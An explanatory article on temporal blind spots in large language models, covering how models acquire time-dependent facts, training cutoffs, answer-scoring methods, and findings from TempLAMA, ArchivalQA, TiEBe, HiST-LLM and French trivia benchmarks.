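# Temporal blind spots in large language models

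## What is a temporal blind spot?

A temporal blind spot is a period, or a way of referring to time, for which a language model gives less reliable factual answers than it does elsewhere. In a typical case, researchers asked Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, "Tom Brady played for which team in 2020?" It answered with the New England Patriots, the American football quarterback's team for the previous 20 years, but Brady had signed with the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in March 2020. He did play one game for the Patriots that January, but it was a play-off from the 2019 season, and few readers would take the question to mean that game. The model's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, so missing information is unlikely to explain the error. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), by Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, introduced the term and reports this example.

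Such mistakes are hard to catch because the wrong answer is usually a real club or a real minister from another year. A lawyer may need the rule that applied when a contract was signed, which may differ from today's. Someone reading an old newspaper needs to know who held an office in the month it was published. Wallat and colleagues mention historical search, legal collections and fact checking as uses that depend on getting the time right. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, adds medicine and finance.

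### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than a list of facts. Training adjusts these parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Whenever a sentence about Brady continues with "Buccaneers", training shifts the parameters to make "Buccaneers" slightly more probable after similar words. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of simply continuing the text.

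Chang, Park and colleagues tracked individual facts through this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and mixed in invented passages, such as an account of a government of Mars, so that the model could not have learned the facts from earlier text. In one version, a passage appeared ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. The probability of the key phrase jumped after each appearance, then fell as the model trained on other text. The jump was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a conclusion that drew on several sentences. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than rewording it, but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two had reached a similar level. How well a model knows a fact therefore depends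 on both how often the fact appears in training and how much the model forgets in between, so a rare fact may fade before it appears again.

Facts that change upset this balance. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) called this problem averaging. Training generally ignores the date of a document, so a model learns "Cavaliers" and "Lakers" as competing endings to the same sentence about the basketball player LeBron James, and may have low confidence in both. Brady's case was more lopsided because there were two decades of text about him and the Patriots and roughly two years about him and the Buccaneers.

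Including a year in the question can determine which answer a model gives. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examined how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters complete sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right ending is Real Madrid, and the same sentence with 2020, where it is Juventus. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when processing each word. The researchers cut individual attention links and measured the probability of the right answer. Cutting the link from the subject's name back to the year lowered this probability when done in the early and middle layers of the network, while cutting the link from the last word back to the year lowered it from the middle layers onward. The year therefore seems to affect the answer both by turning the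 model's representation of "Ronaldo" into something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" and by acting directly at the position where the answer forms. The two effects are roughly additive. Niwa and colleagues looked only at facts for which a model already gave correct and different answers for at least two years, so they explain how models use the year when they succeed, but not how often they succeed.

### Cutoffs, and the two dates of a text

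The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data contains no text. A single date is a simplification. For GPT-6 Astra, a leading model released in September 2026, OpenAI's documentation page (*GPT-6 Astra*) gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, and some data collected up to 6 August 2026.

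Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, the end of its training data and its "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the second as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* For Claude Fable 5.1 both dates are June 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Fable 5.2. A gap like Haiku's is one sign that the effective cutoff, the date up to which the data actually covers a given subject, can fall well before the stated one.

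Developers can still supply later facts in the text that precedes a conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced one such notice, in which Anthropic tells Claude that the company suspended access to two models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Many assistants can also search the web. Research on temporal blind spots mostly concerns closed-book answers, which a model gives from its parameters alone.

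Every text also has two dates. Its creation time is when it was written or published, and its focus time is the period it is about. A 2020 article on the Normandy landings has a creation time of 2020 and a focus time of 1944. A newspaper report on the landings from June 1944 has the same focus time, but its creation time is also 1944. Questions have both dates too. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the query "Winter Olympics 1988", typed today, has today as its creation time and February 1988 as its focus time. A training cutoff limits creation time but sets no lower bound on focus time, and a crawl that began in 2013 can collect a page about the Roman Republic as easily as one about the previous week's election.

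A reader needs both dates to understand a text correctly. In an article published on 4 August 2015, "next week" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows the publication date. The kind of source also matters. Piryani and colleagues note that news archives preserve the view of the time and hold more material around major events, whereas Wikipedia describes the same events in retrospect, with wider coverage and often less detail. Two tests covering 1995 can therefore contain rather different questions if they draw on different sources.

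A dated question, such as "Who led Italy in 1997?", names the time that its answer depends on. The survey's example "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" also depends on a time, but it names an event instead, so whoever answers must first work out the year.

### Accuracy, sensitivity to the year, and the default year

To measure a model's accuracy by year, a tester collects dated questions about each year and computes the share that the model answers correctly. If a model gets 60 of 200 questions right for 1990 and 90 of 200 for 2005, its accuracy is 30% for 1990 and 45% for 2005.

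A tester can also check whether a model's answer changes with the year by varying only the date in the question. Wallat and colleagues report that RedPajama-7B, an open model from 2023, answered "Real Madrid" for all years when asked about Ronaldo's team, although he had moved to Juventus in 2018.

A question may also name no year, and then the model has to assume one. "Which team does Ronaldo play for?" had different right answers in 2012 and 2019. The answer "Juventus" fits 2018 to 2021. One such answer proves little, but many can show the model's default year, the year whose facts it falls back on. Asking the model for today's date doesn't reliably show this. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave the base model OLMo2-7B ten prompts that called for the current year. Its replies averaged 2016, but its choice of verb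 tense after phrases like "In 2022 there" placed the present at 2024. After training on instructions, the model gave 2023 in reply to every prompt.

Ronaldo's career shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a test asks for his club in each year from 2010 to 2020 and accepts either club for 2018. A model that always answers "Real Madrid" gets nine of the eleven years right, missing only 2019 and 2020. A chart of its accuracy by year would suggest solid knowledge of the early 2010s and a blind spot at the end, even though its answer doesn't depend on the year.

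A model has a preference for a period if it tends to pick that period's answer when answers from different periods compete. Higher accuracy for a period doesn't by itself show a preference, because questions about other periods may be harder, or the training data may not have included the facts needed to answer them. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model of 737 million parameters on news from 2010 to 2018. On a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the right answers, it scored 28.1 for questions about those years and 19.8 for questions about 2019 and 2020. Most of the text about 2019 and 2020 lay outside its training data, so a drop would be expected even if the model had no preference for older facts. A model could also have a preference without a difference in accuracy. For example, it could be equally accurate about 2005 and 2015 when a question names the year, and still answer undated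 questions with facts from 2015.

### How tests score a reply

All of these measurements depend on which replies count as correct. Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA, a widely used set of dated questions, from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They chose nine relations, such as playing for a team or holding a position, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each. They then made a separate query for every year from 2010 to 2020 in which an answer held, for a total of 50,310 queries. Where the periods of two answers overlap, both count as correct. A computer must then compare each reply with the accepted answers.

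Exact match is the strictest method. It gives credit only when the reply, after minor cleaning such as the removal of capitals, is identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the key, with recall R, the share of the key's words that also occur in the reply:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For example, the key might be "Tampa Bay Buccaneers" and the reply "Tom Brady played for the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020." The usual procedure drops articles, which leaves nine words in the reply. Three of them match, so P = 3/9. All three words of the key appear in the reply, so R = 1. The reply is entirely correct, but it fails exact match and its F1 is only 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (4/3) = 0.5. A "contains" check, which tests only whether the key appears somewhere in the reply, would accept it.

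| Reply (key: Tampa Bay Buccaneers) | Exact match | F1 | Contains the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa Bay Buccaneers | yes | 1.00 | yes |
| Tom Brady played for the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020 | no | 0.50 | yes |
| The Buccaneers | no | 0.50 | no |
| Either the New England Patriots or the Tampa Bay Buccaneers | no | 0.55 | yes |
| Tampa Bay Rays (a baseball team) | no | 0.67 | no |
| New England Patriots | no | 0.00 | no |

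The answer that names the wrong sport gets a higher F1 score than the correct sentence, and so does the answer that refuses to choose. The contains check marks the refusal correct but rejects a short form that any fan would accept. Some researchers therefore use another model to judge the answers. Wallat and colleagues used BEM, a small language model trained to recognise when two answers to a question mean the same thing. Such a model can allow for differences in wording, but it also adds its own errors to the result.

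The scoring method can change a finding considerably. Alpaca-7B's answers to questions drawn from the *New York Times* archive of 1987 to 2007 scored 4.4% on exact match, 11.0 on F1, 16.5% on the contains check and 30.0% with BEM. The method can also change which model ranks higher. On TempLAMA, RedPajama-7B beat Alpaca-7B by 11.0% to 3.8% on exact match, but Alpaca-7B led by 15.1% to 10.6% on the contains check, presumably because it gave more of its correct answers in longer sentences. Comparisons between years for a single model are less affected, since a wordy style should lower every year's score by a similar proportion, unless the model is wordier about some periods than others.

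## What did the first study across several datasets find?

In the study that introduced the term "temporal blind spot", Wallat and colleagues tested six language models on three existing question sets. They compared the models' accuracy on well-known and obscure events, and across years. They also altered the dates in some questions and sorted the models' errors into types.

The models are long out of date. The largest, text-davinci-003, was no longer available by the time the study appeared in January 2024. OpenAI had given developers until 4 January 2024 to switch to a successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists for shutdown on 28 September 2026. In *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*, a follow-up co-written with Jatowt and Anand, Dumitru, V and colleagues (2025) reported that later models answering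 from memory still had significant trouble matching facts to the right time.

The 2024 scores are therefore out of date, but the researchers' method still matters because any claim that a model knows one year better than another depends on which questions represent each year.

### How researchers made the three question sets

TemporalQuestions contains 1,000 questions about major events between 1987 and 2007. Wang, Jatowt and colleagues assembled it for *Improving question answering for event‑focused questions in temporal collections of news articles* (2021) to test a search system for the archive of the *New York Times*. The questions cover those years because the archive does. The researchers took 581 questions from two history quiz websites, 283 from Wikipedia pages and 136 from older datasets. Half of the questions name a date, as in "Which country officially opens its border to Austria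 in September 1989?" (Hungary), and the other half don't, as in "The dissolution of the Soviet Union occurred after whose resignation?"

*ArchivalQA* covers the same two decades in much finer detail. Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2021) started with 1.8 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1987 and June 2007. They selected about 54,000 by searching the archive for events listed on Wikipedia's pages for individual years. They chose another 55,000 at random so that the questions would also cover minor matters that Wikipedia probably leaves out. A program then marked every name, place, date and similar item in each paragraph, and the language model T5 wrote a question for each item to answer. This produced 6.4 million questions.

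Filters removed more than 90% of the questions. Some filters used simple rules, such as removing duplicates and questions that contain their own answer. To catch subtler faults, the researchers trained small models on hand-labelled examples. One model was trained to find questions whose answer changes over time, such as "What was the unemployment rate in Jordan?" The researchers also used each article's publication date to replace relative dates with absolute ones, so a question about President Clinton's votes in New Jersey "last year" became one about 1996.

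The finished dataset has 532,444 questions. Wang and colleagues put 75,000 questions that contain time expressions into a separate subset. They reserved 60,000 of these for training other systems, but Wallat and colleagues used them as test questions. A typical question might be which tournament the tennis player Paul Haarhuis won in 1998 besides the French Open. The answer is Wimbledon.

Some bad questions remain. Ten annotators read 10,000 questions that had passed all but the last filter and labelled 43% of them bad. The last filter was a model trained on these labels, and 86.74% of the questions it passed in a test sample were good. At that rate, about 8,000 of the 60,000 questions would have a fault, such as a wrong answer, bad grammar or several possible answers. Ten graduate students who rated 5,000 of the finished questions were more generous, giving an average of 4.57 out of 5 for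 whether the given answer fits the question. Even so, some questions are hard to understand. Wallat and colleagues give the example "What was Ankara's official aid bill for in 1997?", with the expected answer "Cyprus".

TempLAMA, the set of 50,310 queries that Dhingra and colleagues built from Wikidata, covers 2010 to 2020. Employers and sports teams account for about 9,000 queries each, and political parties and positions held for over 7,300 each. The rest concern head coaches, chairs of organisations, heads of government, owners and places of study. Dhingra and colleagues considered only facts that began or ended after 2010 and chose people and organisations for which the answer had changed over time. For each relation, they kept the 1,000 subjects that occurred most often. Where Wikidata gave no start date, they assumed the fact had held since the beginning of the period. They warn that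 gaps and errors in Wikidata can make queries incorrect.

Wallat and colleagues rewrote the fill-in-the-blank sentences as questions, and for three relations they swapped what is given and what is missing. For example, a query that gave a team and a year and left a blank for the head coach became a question about which team the coach led. They made the same swap for chairs and heads of government. The three relations account for 13,201 queries, about a quarter of the set. The swap can make the date unnecessary. A question in the new form, "Theresa May is the head of the government of which state in 2017?", has the same answer without the year, whereas a question about who led the British government needs one.

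### The models and their overall scores

The six models differed greatly in size. text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, had 175 billion parameters. Alpaca-7B had 7 billion, and its developers trained it to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003. The other four, Falcon-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B, RedPajama-7B and the smaller RedPajama-3B, were openly available. Each model received the same four sample questions with answers before the real question, along with an instruction to reply "Unknown" to nonsense or to anything without a clear answer.

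Wallat and colleagues say in one passage that text-davinci-003's training data ended in June 2021, and in another that it ended in late 2021. All the models' training data ended after 2020, the last year covered by any of the question sets. The table shows the percentage of replies that BEM, the small model that compares answers by meaning, accepted as correct.

| Model | Training data up to | TemporalQuestions (major events, 1987–2007) | ArchivalQA (details, 1987–2007) | TempLAMA (jobs, teams and offices, 2010–2020) |
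|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 2021 | 75.6 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | mid-2022 | 57.1 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 2023 | 42.6 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 32.6 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 2023 | 28.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| RedPajama-3B | 2023 | 27.1 | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Every model scored about two to three times as high on the major events as on the details, although both sets cover the same years. The period alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do. For example, text-davinci-003 would seem to know the 1990s well if tested with quiz questions, but poorly if tested with ArchivalQA. Scores were also no higher overall for more recent facts. Most models did no better on TempLAMA than on ArchivalQA, even though TempLAMA covers later years and concerns fairly prominent people and organisations.

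Faulty questions explain only a small part of the gap in scores between major events and details. If 13% of the ArchivalQA questions were impossible to answer and text-davinci-003 had done as well on the rest as it did on TemporalQuestions, it would have scored about 66%, more than twice its actual result.

A likelier reason is that far less text exists about the details. Earlier experiments with DrQA, a system that searches a collection of documents and extracts an answer, fit this explanation. On the full ArchivalQA set, Wang and colleagues found that DrQA gave exactly the right answer 7.5% of the time when it searched Wikipedia and 38.1% of the time when it searched the *New York Times* archive. They also found that on the dated half of TemporalQuestions, using only the top-ranked document, DrQA got 18.8% right with Wikipedia and 13.2% with the archive. These differences are partly due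 to how the sets were built, since every ArchivalQA answer comes from the archive and more than a quarter of TemporalQuestions comes from Wikipedia pages. Still, a model that learned its history mainly from Wikipedia and similar pages would have been trained on few of the facts in ArchivalQA.

The models may also have done better on the quiz questions because they had seen some of them word for word in training. The questions come from public websites, and a web crawl could have collected them together with the answers. Wallat and colleagues do not report checking for this.

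A larger model helped mostly with questions about major events. The clearest comparison is between the two RedPajama models, which were trained on the same dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version beat the 3-billion one by 15.5 points on TemporalQuestions but by only 2.1 on ArchivalQA. Similarly, text-davinci-003 beat Alpaca-7B by 18.5 points on TemporalQuestions but by only 0.5 on ArchivalQA, though its ArchivalQA lead was wider under the contains check, at 21.7% to 16.5%.

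The scores also don't show which of these two models is less likely to mislead, because a refusal and a confident error both count as wrong. The researchers read 100 ArchivalQA answers marked wrong from each model and found that text-davinci-003 had often declined to answer. They also found a few cases in which the dataset's own answer was wrong.

Both models did much worse on ArchivalQA questions beginning with "how" or "when" than on those beginning with "who", "what", "where" or "which". On "when" questions, text-davinci-003 was about as weak as Alpaca-7B. Wallat and colleagues suggest that these questions require more awareness of time. They may also demand more precision, because an ArchivalQA answer can be an exact day, such as 26 May 1988, the day a company announced plans to sell its oil and gas business.

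### Accuracy from year to year

Wallat and colleagues analysed accuracy by year using the roughly 27,000 ArchivalQA questions that name a year, an average of about 1,300 per year, and scored the replies with the contains check. Their main charts show text-davinci-003, Alpaca-7B and RedPajama-7B, with a trend line that averages pairs of neighbouring years. The paper reports "a slight trend of improvement" over the period, with the best results for 2005 to 2007. It includes no table of values for the curves and doesn't describe the improvement more precisely.

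They then repeated the analysis with TempLAMA, which has about 4,600 queries per year. Accuracy again rose at first, peaked in 2015 and 2017, and then fell towards 2020. TemporalQuestions was too small for this analysis, since its 1,000 questions cover 21 years, an average of fewer than 50 per year.

The fall surprised the researchers because all six models in the 2024 study had some opportunity to learn the facts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. Their training data ran to at least June 2021, whereas Dhingra and colleagues trained their model on news up to 2018.

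An appendix has charts for the other three models and for exact match and F1 scores. Wallat and colleagues describe the trends there as similar, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one model or one scoring method. It could still come from the questions, because all six models answered the same ones. Wallat and colleagues report no test of statistical significance in the paper or its appendix, and the weaker models' curves depend on few correct answers. Falcon-7B got 7.5% of ArchivalQA right on the contains check, which would be about 100 right answers in an average year.

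TempLAMA's selection rule could cause part of the fall. The dataset includes only facts that began or ended after 2010. For example, a politician's party membership that began in the 1980s and ended in 2015 can be the answer to a question about 2010, but one that was still current in 2020 is excluded. Long-standing facts therefore gradually drop out as the years approach 2020, and newer facts make up a growing share of the questions.

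This matters because long-standing facts seem to be easier for a model trained on many years of text. When Dhingra and colleagues compared such a model with models trained on a single year of news, it did better on answers that had held for a long time but worse on answers that had held for less than five years. Scores could therefore decline towards 2020 even if a model answered questions about facts of the same duration equally well in every year. Wallat and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The answers for 2020 may also be less reliable than the rest, because Dhingra and colleagues copied Wikidata in November of that year, when volunteers might not yet have entered the latest changes.

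The two curves can't be joined into one record of what the models knew about each year, because the datasets contain different kinds of questions. ArchivalQA's are largely about obscure details from the news up to 2007, while TempLAMA's are about careers and offices from 2010 onwards, and neither dataset covers 2008 or 2009. If a model did better on 2015 in TempLAMA than on 1995 in ArchivalQA, the type of question could account for the whole difference. Accuracy alone also can't show whether models "prioritize" recent knowledge, though Wallat and colleagues present the curves as evidence on that question.

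### Two untested explanations

Wallat and colleagues suggest that the rise in ArchivalQA reflects a "forgetting effect", in which older years receive less attention than recent ones. Earlier studies had observed this in news archives and in tweets about history. The term refers mainly to forgetting by society, not to the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured when a model trained on other text. Dhingra and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2021. They pointed out that web collections contain more new documents than old ones, because more people now publish online and site owners update old pages. A model may then fail to learn facts that were true only in a period with few documents.

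Wallat and colleagues suggest that temporal inertia explains the drop after 2017. When a footballer changes clubs, pages that mention the old club stay online, and for some time they outnumber those that mention the new one. A model that learns from all of them may keep giving the old answer. The researchers add that a model that properly used publication dates could, in theory, learn the change from a single reliable document.

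Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either against training data. The researchers could have counted how often the training text mentions each year, or how often it gives the old and the new answer to the same question, and compared these counts with the models' accuracy. This was possible for at least two of the six models, the RedPajama ones, because their training dataset was public.

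Without counts, the two explanations together can fit almost any curve that rises and then falls, because neither predicts where the peak should be. Comparing models could have provided a partial check. If inertia causes the fall, a model with later training data should peak later, other things being equal, because the web has had more time to catch up. The models' training data ended at different times between 2021 and 2023, but Wallat and colleagues do not say which model peaked in 2015 and which in 2017.

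## Do later tests find the same strong and weak periods?

Later tests only partly find the same strong and weak periods. In two of them, models again do worse on the newest years, but the drop begins in 2023 instead of before 2020, which fits the models' later training data. In three tests that reach much further back, models score higher on older periods, whereas Wallat and colleagues found that scores rose slightly from 1987 to 2007. It is doubtful that models know the distant past better, because the questions about it tend to be of a different kind.

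### The decline before 2020 does not reappear

The two tests of recent years both cover the period in which accuracy on TempLAMA declined. The first is the Timely Events Benchmark, which Almeida, Bonás and colleagues introduced in *TiEBe* (2025). They started from Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events, worldwide and in 22 individual countries, from 2015 to April 2025. The entries usually cite news articles. The researchers gave each article they could retrieve to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which wrote questions that make sense to someone who hasn't read the article. They told the model to avoid anything still changing, such as a death toll, and to name the date where necessary. This produced 17,370 questions in English, and translations of 6,076 of them into local languages brought the total to 23,446.

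Nine models answered the questions in April 2025. Six had a stated training cutoff in 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the French model Mistral-large and two Chinese Qwen models. The other three, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had cutoffs in July or August 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the replies, counting refusals as wrong. On a sample of 200 replies, it agreed with a human marker 88.5% of the time. It was slightly stricter, accepting 53.0% of the replies compared with the human's 58.5%.

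Almeida and colleagues divided the questions into four periods. Accuracy was roughly level across 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, then dropped for 2023–2025. Most models also refused to answer much more often in the last period.

The second test uses much smaller models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, which have roughly 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) is mainly about how models represent years internally, but it also reports scores by year. Its dataset, ChronosAlign, draws on Wikidata and Wikipedia and has about 26,000 questions with answers for 2010 to 2025, such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" The models' F1 scores were fairly level from 2015 onwards but dipped for 2023 and 2024. The dip also appeared when the question asked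 who had won "recently" or mentioned no time.

The same paper's F1 scores of around 0.9 for every year from 2020 to 2024 aren't a fair measure of what the models know, because they come from 100 questions that the researchers drew from those the models answered with high confidence. Scores were much lower on randomly chosen questions from another dataset, TAQA. When the question named the year, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.20 for 2004, 0.26 for 2015 and between 0.21 and 0.23 for 2020 to 2022. With at most 200 questions for each year, chance could easily explain differences of this size.

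Neither test shows a clear decline between 2017 and 2020. For TiEBe, the type of question may explain this. The result of a 2019 election doesn't change afterwards, so there is no outdated answer for a model to keep giving, and temporal inertia should matter little. This explanation doesn't work for ChronosAlign, where the previous year's winner is an obvious wrong answer for a model to give.

A better explanation for both is that the weak years shift with the training data. For the models in the 2024 study, 2018 to 2020 were among the last years before the training cutoff. For the later models, those years were further from the cutoff, and the drop came in 2023 and 2024 instead. This fits the prediction that a model trained on later text should also peak later, and it counts against the idea that 2018 to 2020 are hard in themselves. But it can't show whether inertia or a lack of text makes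 the newest years hard. The TempLAMA decline may also have come from how Dhingra and colleagues selected their facts, in which case we shouldn't expect later tests to reproduce it.

### Missing training data explains much of the recent drop

TiEBe's last period covers the 28 months from January 2023 to April 2025. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, so 18 of those months come after its training data ends. GPT-4.1's cutoff is July 2024, so nine months come after its data ends. Both models were bound to do poorly on the months after their cutoffs.

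A comparison of the two models shows how large this effect is. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 percentage points over the whole test, but by only 2 points on events before 2023. About 41% of the questions concern 2023–2025. If both leads are averages over all the questions, then the lead on the last period, L, has to satisfy

0.59 × 2 + 0.41 × L = 14

which makes L about 31 points. GPT-4.1 had therefore gained a great deal of knowledge about recent events and very little about earlier ones, which is also how Almeida and colleagues interpret the result. Someone who saw only the overall scores might conclude that the newer model was much better informed about the past decade in general.

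Because the last period is so wide, its average also can't show whether accuracy fell before a model's cutoff or only after it, which matters more for temporal blind spots. A model could be as accurate about the month before its cutoff as about 2016 and then fail completely on everything afterwards, or its accuracy could begin to fall a year before the cutoff. Both would lower the average for 2023–2025. The level scores for 2021–2022 suggest that, for questions about events, any weakness before the cutoff was fairly short, because six of the nine models had cutoffs in 2023 and 2022 was therefore the last full year in their training data.

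Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, declined unusually many questions, even about events well before its cutoff, which lowered its overall score.

### Since 2015, place has mattered more than the year

On TiEBe, accuracy on events up to 2022 varied far more between countries than between periods. For nine of the 22 countries, accuracy on these events was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. With later events included, 12 countries were at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, was 41 points.

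The year is therefore a rather poor guide to whether an answer is reliable. Someone asking about Congolese politics in 2016 would have had more reason to doubt the answer than someone asking about American politics in 2022, even though 2022 is closer to the cutoff. A country's gross domestic product was a better guide. Its rank correlation with the models' average accuracy was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.15 for population.

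Gaps this large can also distort comparisons between periods, because the mix of countries changes. Mexico accounts for 1,460 of the 6,459 questions about 2018–2020, but only 50 of the 2,787 about 2015–2017. A flat line could therefore hide a small improvement or decline within individual countries. The changing mix is less likely to explain GPT-4.1's lead of about 31 points on the last period, because both models answered the same questions.

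### Early societies and the problem of easy guesses

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, covers by far the longest time span. It tests expert historical knowledge using the Seshat Global History Databank, in which researchers record what scholars know about past societies. The test draws on 36,000 data points about some 600 societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question concerns one feature of one society. For example, did Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, have specialised government buildings between 5100 and 4700 BCE? The possible answers are "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", and the last two apply when the evidence is only indirect. The databank's answer here is "inferred absent".

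Because 47% of the right answers are "present", a model could score 47% by giving that answer every time. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They calculated separately how often a model was right when the correct answer was "present", when it was "absent", and so on, and then averaged the four results:

balanced accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

A model that always answers "present" gets 100% on one part and 0% on the other three, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. In August 2024, the seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4-turbo).

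The table shows balanced accuracy for a selection of periods.

| Period | Data points | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–8000 BCE | 34 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 29.2 | 36.1 |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 55.3 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 45.1 |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 53.5 | 48.6 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| 500 BCE–0 | 4,029 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 39.7 |
| 1000–1500 CE | 7,343 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
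| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 31.0 | 35.7 |

All seven models scored lower on 1500–2000 CE than on their average across periods. The decline was steepest for GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, which fell from 55.8% for 8000–6000 BCE to 35.0% for 1500–2000 CE. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, since GPT-4-turbo's 95% confidence intervals for the two periods don't overlap (48.0% to 62.5% for the earlier and 37.4% to 40.0% for the later).

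The first row of the table is best ignored because it rests on 34 data points, and three of the seven models scored exactly 33.3% there. A model would get that score by giving the same answer every time if only three of the four possible answers were ever correct in that period.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that models handle the limited knowledge about early history well but struggle with the complexities of later periods. However, early societies may simply be easier to guess about. Nobody needs to have read about a village of 7500 BCE to know that it had no written fiction. One of the worked examples that the models received before the questions gives "absent" as the answer for fiction in a society of 7800–7200 BCE.

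Balanced accuracy rules out only the simplest version of this objection, since answering "absent" to everything would again score just 25%, provided that all four answers occur. But suppose a model knows only that early societies were small and simple. It would recognise most of the absent features, such as writing or a bureaucracy, and many of the present ones. In an invented example, it might get 90% of the "absent" cases right, 70% of the "present" ones and 30% of each inferred kind, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. For a kingdom of 1600 CE, where many features could plausibly have existed or not, the same model might get 50%, 50%, 25% and 25%, or 37.5% overall. This drop is close to GPT-4-turbo's actual decline, yet this hypothetical model has learned no more about particular societies in one period than in the other.

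The tables by period give only the combined score for the four answers. Separate results for each answer in each period would help settle the matter, and a comparison with a simple guesser that knows only the date and the feature would be even better. The researchers also report results for a version with just "present" and "absent", but only for the whole dataset. Models scored between 57.6% and 63.2% on that version, where guessing would earn 50%.

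In the paper's appendix, Hauser and colleagues address a different concern, that later periods might score lower because they have more data points. They point to the Basin of Mexico, where the number of data points is about the same throughout 5000–1000 BCE and GPT-4-turbo still did better on the earlier part. This is one region with 314 data points in total, and its earlier societies were presumably simpler too, which could also explain the better score.

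Some errors may also come more from the databank's labels than from ignorance of the past. Another worked example concerns professional military officers in the French kingdom of 987–1150. The note beside it lists the constable as one of the four great officers of the crown, yet the correct answer is "inferred present", not "present". A historian could know the period well and still choose the wrong option. The low scores for recent centuries are therefore weak evidence that models know less about them.

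Region mattered less here than on TiEBe. The seven models' average balanced accuracy ranged from 35.5% for Oceania to 42.1% for Latin America, a spread of 6.6 points. The difference between 8000–6000 BCE and 1500–2000 CE was 9.4 points.

### Old history and new pop songs

Models also do better on quiz questions about the past, and the subject of the questions explains much of the effect. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, collected 8,640 French multiple-choice questions from a public quiz website, with 30 questions on each of 288 topics. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

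Averaged over all 30 models, accuracy was 61% on questions labelled "historical", which presumably means before 1950. It was 58% for the 1950s, 54% for the 1960s and 1970s, and between 49% and 52% for every decade from the 1980s to the 2020s. Mosolova and Seddah's detailed results suggest that the decline was over by the 1980s, since accuracy was as low for that decade as for the 2010s, although they describe a decrease towards the present, especially for the 2000s to 2020s. Accuracy on timeless questions, which they put among the easiest, was 54%, no higher than for the 1960s.

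A language model assigned the period labels, and two people who checked 100 questions judged 79.5% of the labels correct. With about one label in five wrong, real differences between decades could look smaller than they are.

Mosolova and Seddah observe that accuracy declines less for several larger models. Aya-32B dropped 8 points, from 79% on historical questions to 71% on questions about the 2010s, compared with an average drop of 12 points. Llama-3-70B, however, dropped 15 points, from 77% to 62%. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gap between historical and recent questions wasn't reliably smaller.

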